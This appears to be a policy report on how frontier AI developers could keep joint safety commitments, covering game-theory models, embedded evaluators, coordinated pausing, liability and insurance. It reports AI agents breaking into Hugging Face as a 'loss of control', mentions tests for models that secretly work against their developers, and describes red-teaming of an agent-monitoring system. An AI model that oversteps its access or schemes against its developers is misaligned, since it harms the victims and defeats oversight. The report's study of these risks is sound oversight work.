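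Rules may leave development speed uncovered, as the Accord does. In Gan's model of three companies, requiring each to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The probability would fall to about 4% if the companies also agreed on a common speed. Without that agreement, they offset part of the safety gain by moving computing power from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50% to 75%. This shift is unrealistically easy in the model because the companies earn nothing from customers during the race. Real developers need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the gain.

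## What would make members keep their commitments?

Under a joint limit on development speed, each developer would gain by going slightly faster than it had promised while the others held back. No existing arrangement has a published penalty for doing so. Members therefore keep their word mainly if they fear how the others would later respond to a breach, and if the others can detect one.

### The value of future cooperation

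In the earlier examples, each company decided once. Real developers deal with one another year after year, so a company that cheats can expect a response. Suppose two developers agree to be careful. In this invented example, each earns $6 billion per period while both are careful. A developer that secretly cuts corners earns $10 billion per period until the other finds out. Cooperation then ends for good, and each earns $2 billion per period.

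If the other company finds out after one period, the cheating company gains 4 once and then loses 4 in every later period. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on δ, the weight the company gives to a payoff one period away. With a δ of 0.8, $1 billion next period counts as $0.8 billion now, and $1 billion the period after that counts as $0.64 billion. Permanent care is worth 6/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so care is at least as good when δ is at least 0.5.

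If a company can cheat unseen for four periods, it earns 10 in each. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. The company therefore keeps its promise only if it values profit at the time its rival reacts at least half as much as profit today.

| Periods before the rival reacts | Lowest weight that sustains care |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

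The weight depends on a company's impatience and on the chance that the competition will continue in its present form. Impatience alone is rarely a problem, since a company that discounts profits by 10% a year easily meets these conditions. But a developer might see a 30% chance each quarter that something will end the competition, such as a new law or a breakthrough by a third company. Its weight would then be at most 0.7 for one quarter and 0.49 for two, so its rival would have to catch a breach within a single quarter.

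Repeated dealings could also hold together the full coalition of five from the earlier example, which fell apart when the companies decided only once. Each member nets $10 billion per period when all five take the safety measure. A member that stops gains $12 billion until the others react, then nothing if they stop too. It will stay in if it gives the next period's gains at least one-sixth the weight of the current period's. The others' threat to stop is believable in that no company gains by resuming alone once everybody has stopped. It is less believable in that all five would be better off forgiving the offender and starting again, and a member that expects forgiveness has little to fear.

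Endless punishment also means that one false suspicion of cheating destroys the agreement. Shorter punishments avoid this, but they deter cheating only if developers put somewhat more weight on future payoffs. In the example with two developers, that weight must be at least 0.62 if the punishment is two periods of mutual carelessness and 0.54 if it is three, compared with 0.5 for endless punishment.

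### When one breach could win the race

The threat of retaliation can fail if a company could win by cheating before anybody retaliates. Suppose that cheating gives a company a probability p of permanently winning the race, and that the winner then earns 10 in every period whatever its rival does. The weight the company must put on the future for care to be worthwhile rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − p). That weight is 0.67 if the chance of winning is 25%, and 1 if the chance is 50%. In the second case, even a company that cared about the distant future as much as the present would have no reason to keep its promise.

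A decisive lead would probably earn more than an ordinary period of cheating. If the winner earned 22 per period, a 20% chance of gaining that lead would be enough to make cheating worthwhile despite the threat of punishment. AI that helps to build its successors is therefore a serious problem for voluntary agreements. If a small lead can grow by itself, a few months of secret work might be decisive. Early detection brings the punishment forward and leaves the cheater with a smaller lead.

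### How rivals could discover a breach

Everyone can see a public release, but few people outside a company can see what it is training or how it uses its models internally. Incident reports take the least effort to collect, but they depend on a company noticing its own failure and admitting it. OpenAI took about a week to suspect that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called that break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A duty to report would help other developers most if failing to report an incident were itself a breach and somebody could check the logs.

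Rivals can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults, but these tests covered only released models, so neither company learned what the other was training. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which having developers scrutinize one another was among the least popular proposals. Respondents still tended to agree with it, giving it an average score of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who worked for developers supported it somewhat more than academics did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

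A shared evaluator can compare rivals without revealing their secrets to each other. The non-profit METR tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This was a considerable advance on the earlier trials that *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes, when METR had no formal arrangements with developers.

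Reviewers who work from documents see only what the company gives them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version of its risk report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even when supplying this much evidence, a company determined to deceive its reviewers would choose it carefully. Such selection is harder when reviewers work inside the company. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

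### The terms for embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan for slowing down relies mainly on embedded evaluators for verification. He wants them to examine the training process as well as the finished model, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman responded in September 2026 by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced different terms.

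| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Risk assessment across the company | Separate projects on alignment tests, training, monitoring and model internals |
| **Access** | Six people with company hardware, office space and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data, documents and staff, which vary by assessor |
| **Main limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; restrictions on conversations with staff |
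| **Redaction** | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute it publicly | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information; assessors may explain the effect on their conclusions |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement with METR as a way to be accountable without publishing details that could help attackers or competitors. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published, and Anthropic relaxed its position during the talks. METR gets better terms than Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical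 and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired results. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

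These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. Its earlier contracts, excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required assessors to get written approval before publishing any research and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Now Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also promises to tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

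Transluce nevertheless writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The company also has legitimate reasons for caution, since much of the information an evaluator wants would also be useful to a thief.

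The scope of the assessments matters even more to other coalition members than these restrictions do. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A rival that is holding back because OpenAI promised to do the same would learn little from a good report on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The ban on publishing results for internal-only models also hides information the rival needs.

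Evaluators also need time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, at first for two days and eventually for six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than people. Short visits work better for studying a single incident than for checking a continuing promise, because a company can break the promise after the visitors leave.

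Publication delays also weaken the incentive to keep commitments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for a broken promise it lengthens the period in which a member can benefit from cheating. A coalition could have evaluators tell the other members about a breach immediately and publish the technical details later.

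Anthropic's independence criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares, but developers still choose their own evaluators. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason, like the Accord's paid auditors, to stay on good terms with the company, because it needs access to do its work.

### Coordinated pausing

Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but developers must also agree on what happens next. Alaga and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers should pause together. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software weaknesses or helping to make biological weapons, its developer would pause training and deployment of that model and similar ones. It would also restrict access to similar models already in use and withhold related research. Other developers would then take the same steps with their own similar models. During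 the pause, the first developer would contain the model, work out why it failed and add safeguards.

In all four versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe, a failed test triggers a collective pause. The versions differ in who runs the tests, who enforces the pause and who ends it. A developer that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason not to test very hard. That reason is weaker when all developers pause together, because the developer loses time but not its position relative to the others.

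| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
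| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator, with power to fine | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because developers who test their own models can, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the models below the danger threshold. A contract is stricter, but a company could pay the penalty and continue. They doubt that developers would sign one and leave open whether competition law would allow it. A legal requirement would be the most binding but depends on legislators. They think the mutual auditor is close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

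METR comes closest to being a mutual auditor, since it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. To fill that role, it would need each company's permission to warn the other, and authority to decide when work could resume. Companies may be unwilling to give one organisation that much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars in revenue. Using several auditors would spread the power, but they might disagree on what counts as a failure, and a developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

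Alaga and Schuett also do not say how dangerous a model must be to fail, which is the most important threshold in the scheme. They want it to be high, because pausing is so intrusive, but low enough to catch models capable of severe harm. Nor do they define how similar another company's model must be before that company has to stop. A company that wanted to continue would have room to argue over both points.

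Under Amodei's 2026 conditions for a credible slowdown, embedded evaluators would confirm that a company had taken adequate time to make each model safe, whether or not the model had failed a test. This could catch dangers that a fixed set of tests misses. But "adequate time" is harder to check than a failed test, so such a slowdown depends more on the evaluators' judgement and independence.

In the survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett urged the Frontier Model Forum to make a pausing commitment a condition of membership. The Forum's published conditions still require only a review process that could lead a company to delay or suspend a release.

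### How developers have kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's publicly disclosed conduct against a detailed rubric. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

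These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would score zero. Companies have better reasons to keep quiet about security than about most other promises, so the 17% probably understates what they do. But coalition members respond to what they can see, and good conduct that nobody can verify gives a rival no more reason to cooperate than bad conduct would.

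Reviews of the Seoul commitments show that companies can publish a safety policy without publishing a strong one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies did not say at what level of capability they would pause development. The criteria were demanding and the review covered only the documents, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise. However, many of the promises were too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

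A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having done everything it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current policy defines the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The current policy did not include the detailed warning signs promised in the first version. It is reasonable to revise a policy as knowledge improves, but rivals can't rely much on a commitment that a company can rewrite alone. A coalition could require members to get the others' consent, or at least give advance notice, before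 changing their commitments.

The September 2026 promises of access are a more recent test. Anthropic announced METR's access about a month after Amodei's pledge, while OpenAI's first agreements fell short of the access Altman had promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, described outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that the company had already promised in public. Balesni may have a grievance but was close to the work. The programme is a pilot, and OpenAI could still meet the pledge by widening it.

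### Sanctions a coalition could impose

Proving a breach deters members only if a penalty follows. The enforcement powers of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) are not yet settled. Expulsion, the obvious penalty for a club, would reward the offender in the example of five developers, because a company outside the coalition is $2 billion better off as long as the others carry on. Expulsion therefore deters breaches only if membership brings private benefits worth more than $2 billion.

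A large developer could probably manage without the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum share, and if it were expelled, the other members would lose whatever information it had been sharing. By contrast, a broker that FINRA expels can no longer work in the industry. A coalition of developers could come closer to having that power if governments or large customers required developers to hold its certificate. Until then, it could use smaller penalties, such as suspending a member's vote or access to shared research, which punish the member without releasing it from its obligations.

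Fines avoid the problem with expulsion, but they must be larger when cheating is less likely to be caught. In the example with two developers, one that cheats unnoticed for four periods gains 4 in each, or 16 in total without discounting. A fine of 16 would cancel that gain only if detection were certain. If the others catch half of all cheating, the fine must be at least 32. Members might refuse to pay that much, so the coalition would do better to collect deposits in advance. Sharing liability for one another's accidents would also put members' money at stake and give them a reason to monitor each other.

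Publicity about broken commitments needs no contract and can reach customers, employees and governments at once. But members who share a reputation have reason to keep one another's failures quiet. Evaluators who publish under their own names are better placed to publicize a breach, provided that the company cannot edit it out. Transluce's plan to list the requests that OpenAI refuses is useful because it can show readers that the company withheld something without revealing its secrets. OpenAI replied to the November criticism that it would deepen the assessments over time, but that reply required no immediate change.

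## Can shared liability or insurance make developers pay for harm to outsiders?

A coalition's penalties enforce its members' promises to one another, whereas a court can order a developer to compensate people to whom it promised nothing. Contributors to Lawfare argued in 2024 that the prospect of adverse judgments and expensive settlements can lead AI companies to adopt safer practices. Liability therefore gives a developer a financial reason to prevent accidents, even though it pays only after one happens.

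The invented measure described earlier costs a developer $5 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm. A developer that bears 3% of the harm, or $3 billion, refuses it. If the developer expected to compensate every victim in full, it would count the whole $100 billion and take the measure without a coalition. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses, it would count at least $10 billion, which is enough for this measure but not one that cost $20 billion.

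How much victims recover depends partly on the legal rule. Under negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), which discusses the Hugging Face break-in, the British law firm Stewarts says that showing an agent had "gone rogue" would probably not establish fault unless the operator had also failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the breach.

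### When the harm exceeds the company's wealth

Victims who win in court can collect only what the company has. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes, a problem that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of harm, it pays at most a fifth of the damages. A safety measure that lowered the chance of that disaster by one percentage point would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but it would save the company only $10 billion in expected payments. A measure that halved the damage to $2.5 trillion would save the company nothing, because the damages would still bankrupt it.

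*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Some AI companies could now pay for a disaster on Katrina's scale. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and an expected market value of more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims could not count on collecting the full market value, since the shares would lose much of their value if Anthropic caused a catastrophe.

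Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that limited wealth is the main reason large developers take too little care. Trout finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, while several startups probably could not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. The race for customers, free riding on safety research and founders' overconfidence seem to Trout to matter more. If so, making developers pay more after a disaster would change their behavior less than their finances alone would lead one to expect.

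### Making other developers cover the shortfall

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes shared residual liability, which would make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. It would work in four steps:

1. A court finds a developer liable for a catastrophe under whatever liability law applies.
2. That developer pays until it has nothing left.
3. The other frontier developers must together pay the remaining damages.
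4. A formula divides this bill according to how risky each company is, judged by such things as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Friedman takes the idea from American state insurance guaranty associations, which collect money from a state's solvent insurers to pay the claims of an insolvent insurer's customers. The formula resembles the one that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge riskier banks more for deposit insurance.

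Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A is worth $1 trillion and causes $1.8 trillion of harm. A pays everything it has, which leaves $800 billion unpaid. If the formula assigns one unit of risk to B, two each to C and D, and three to E, then B owes $100 billion, C and D owe $200 billion each, and E owes $300 billion.

Suppose A could have spent $12 billion beforehand to lower the chance of this disaster by one percentage point. This would have been worth $18 billion to the world but only $10 billion to A, so A would have refused. The other four would have saved $8 billion in expected payments, so they could have contributed $3 billion and left everyone better off. Under the share-of-harm rule, the five together would count all of the harm that courts made them pay for, instead of the 15% in the earlier example.

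The four would also want to know whether A was taking the measure. Friedman expects companies in this position to monitor one another, agree on audits and share safety tools, since a company saves money when its tool prevents a rival's disaster. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The mutual could offer more cover to members that met higher standards. Friedman thinks developers could find useful precautions faster than regulators, because developers know more about the technology.

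However, monitoring has a free-rider problem. If E pays for an inspection that lowers the chance of A's disaster by one percentage point, E saves $3 billion in expected payments and the other three save $5 billion between them, so each company would rather someone else did the inspecting. Inspectors also need A's permission, because sharing a rival's debts does not by itself give a company the right to see the rival's training runs. The scheme would work better if the law gave developers, or an evaluator acting for them, a right of access.

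The industry's combined wealth limits what a shared liability scheme can pay. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could cover a $5 trillion disaster only by losing everything they had.

### How American reactor operators cover one another

American nuclear power has used a version of this arrangement for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, compensation for the public comes in two layers. The first is private insurance, and the owners of each reactor site must buy $500 million of it, at an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

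If an accident does more damage than that, every operator in the country pays a share, up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. With 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total available for one accident at about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5% surcharge. Operators owe nothing above that cap, and Congress decides whether to help the remaining victims.

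In return for the cap, operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, and the first layer can pay victims quickly. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the most for any accident so far. The second layer, which no accident has yet required, would pay slowly. Operators owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

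Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares operators the cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, little more than half that amount. Supporters reply that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all.

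Price-Anderson also gives the operator at fault a weaker incentive than Friedman's scheme would. In the second layer, careless and careful operators with one reactor each pay the same amount. The careless operator probably loses its plant as well, which is a strong reason to avoid accidents, but that loss does not depend on how much harm its neighbours suffer.

The blogger Reddy thinks that shared liability helped to bring about the nuclear industry's safety institute. The dates give more support to Trout, who points out that Congress added the shared layer of liability in 1975, but that operators created no mutual or effective body for policing themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Four years is a short test, though, and operators may have thought a large accident very unlikely. AI developers might think the same about their own systems. Trout concludes that people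 respond more to premiums they pay every year than to a bill that may never come.

### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance can make customers less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit this by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, making them bear part of each loss and refusing to cover those who ignore basic precautions. They sometimes fund safety research too. American car insurers founded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and so would gain from a law requiring such insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

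The evidence Trout collects is mixed. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. Insurers make more effort with a few large customers than with thousands of small ones. Mutuals, which are owned by their customers, do especially well because the customers keep the savings from preventing accidents.

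Insurers do worst when avoiding blame is cheaper than avoiding harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about security failures hidden. Strict liability removes much of the reward for legal manoeuvres, so Trout thinks it works better with insurance than negligence does. Insurers also struggle with harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos.

Trout proposes requiring only the few leading AI developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer that a company owns and that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's decisions. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make existing insurers provide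 the cover jointly if the developers did not. A requirement that covered many companies for $100 million each and let insurers exclude catastrophes would achieve little.

| | Shared residual liability | Price-Anderson | Trout's insurance requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays first** | The developer at fault, with all it has | The site's insurer, up to $500 million | The developer's insurer, up to $2 billion or more |
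| **Who pays next** | Other developers, according to their riskiness | All operators, equally for each reactor | The developer itself, unless the law caps its liability |
| **Limit** | The industry's combined wealth | About $16.3 billion | The insurance plus what the developer owns |
| **When careful companies pay** | After a rival's disaster | Small premiums every year, a larger sum after an accident | Every year |

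The sums insured look small beside the harm. If an insurer covered $2 billion of a $5 trillion disaster, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save it $20 million in expected payments, while a developer that stood to lose its full value of $1 trillion would save $10 billion. The insurer could still be useful despite having much less at stake, because it would not be competing for AI customers and would employ people to think about disasters. It could also refuse to insure a careless developer. If the law barred uninsured companies from training frontier models, insurers would in effect decide which companies could train them.

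### What insurers will cover now

In late 2026 no developer could buy anything close to the cover Trout proposes. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that such cover does not exist. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relays reports that OpenAI had up to about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

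Insurers worry more about many linked claims than about one large one. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, cites an executive at the broker Aon who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, and insurers normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. Anthropic similarly warns investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

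Insurers are preparing to stop covering AI risks under ordinary business policies. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard American policy forms published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader clause from the insurer Berkley that excludes any claim attributable to the use or development of AI "by any person or entity". Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026, but notes that few are in use yet. The broker Marsh has threatened to recommend other insurers to clients whose insurers impose such exclusions.

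A business with silent cover may recover its losses after an AI agent attacks it, and Stewarts thinks that typical cyber policies would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The victim's insurer then bears the loss. If insurers exclude AI, the victim bears it. In either case, the developer pays nothing unless somebody sues it.

### Who ends up paying for whom

Under shared residual liability, careful companies would pay for careless ones. Friedman replies that the company at fault would lose everything before its rivals paid anything, and that safer companies would pay smaller shares. If lawmakers preferred to keep that company in business, perhaps because it was about to make a safety breakthrough, they could require it to repay its rivals over time. Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists because the public bears whatever a bankrupt company can't pay, and that shared liability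 would move this cost to other developers, who can put pressure on the reckless company.

Sharing liability according to computing power, model size or revenue works well for the public but is less reassuring for a careful developer. These measures mostly reflect a company's size, so a developer that doubled its safety work without changing its size would owe the same share. One reckless company could also bankrupt the safest ones along with itself, so it might be wise to cap each company's payment, as the Price-Anderson Act does. A mutual insurer that inspected its members could set fairer shares than a formula based on size.

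Developers abroad are harder to include. If a foreign developer with no assets or customers in the country caused a disaster, either domestic companies would pay for harm done by a rival they could not inspect, or victims would go uncompensated. Charging only domestic developers could also shift development abroad. Nuclear power has a treaty for this problem, under which each member country sets up its own compensation system and contributes to a common fund. The NRC estimates that the fund would add about $57 million after an accident in the United States, less than half a percent of what American operators would provide themselves.

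### Proving who caused the harm

All of these schemes depend on someone first establishing that a developer is liable. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely find developers liable, their rivals will have little reason to fear sharing the bill. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that the secrecy of many AI companies makes it hard to verify their safety claims or to assign liability after an accident. They propose a standard way for developers to document their safety work, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare.

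Under strict liability, victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, drafted a model bill for American states that would impose strict liability by treating frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends the bill by arguing that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. Victims would still have to show which company's model did the damage, which Hugging Face could not do by itself in July. This would be even harder if a criminal had used several models, or one downloaded to a private computer. Reddy suggests that the law could presume a link in some cases and leave the developer to disprove it.

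Courts could in principle raise damages to make up for the cases that victims fail to prove, just as a coalition could raise its fines to make up for undetected cheating. That works for small accidents, but not when the harm already exceeds what the company can pay.

Liability may even discourage developers from looking for danger, because whatever they find could become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability's effects "actively perverse" in certain respects and notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence law, with qualifications, as the most flexible general tool while regulation is weak, but wants public bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate developers before harm occurs. Such investigators would also make lawsuits easier to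 win by creating a record that the company did not control.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and AI has caused no catastrophe they could use. Reddy thinks this is a bigger obstacle than it was for nuclear power, where designs changed slowly and physics limited how a reactor could fail. Trout replies that insurers handle rare events fairly well once they know what to look for. Terrorism and pandemic closures caused ruinous losses because insurers had not considered them, and nobody else had priced them correctly either. An insurer can also set conditions without knowing the exact odds, as cyber insurers do when they require extra login checks. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would make it pay something for expanding quickly, though it would do little to reward care.

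Insurance could not compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability cannot eliminate catastrophic risk. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller disasters would also make the worst ones less likely, which is plausible if both kinds of disaster would start with an AI system escaping control. For disasters that no private insurer can cover, Trout suggests that the government charge developers a premium in advance. The premium would act as a tax on the risk and could fund safety research.

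If a $5 trillion disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the premium would be $5 billion a year. If officials thought the chance was ten times higher or lower, the premium would be $50 billion or $500 million, so developers would have a strong incentive to argue for the lowest estimate. The premium would also have to fall when a company became safer. The US oil spill fund collects a fixed tax on every barrel, and Trout counts such funds among the worst for moral hazard because a careful oil company pays the same per barrel as a careless one.

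## What has self-regulation achieved in other industries?

Other dangerous industries have had the kinds of disasters that AI developers fear, and some responded by policing themselves. In the United States, nuclear operators, chemical companies, airlines and stockbrokers have all tried self-regulation, with very different powers and results.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A presidential inquiry told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and two months later the plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every operator, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

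INPO's main tool is inspection by peers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, described these inspections. Every two years, a team of about 20 people examined each site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant.

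At an annual conference, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives and read out each site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The grading evidently gets executives' attention. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant, but knew less about its coal-fired ones.

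Better grades also lower premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual through which owners insure their own plants. An owner that left INPO would have to show the mutual that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. None had tried by 2011. The premiums reflect the owner's losses and not harm to the public, which the Price-Anderson Act covers, though a serious accident usually causes both.

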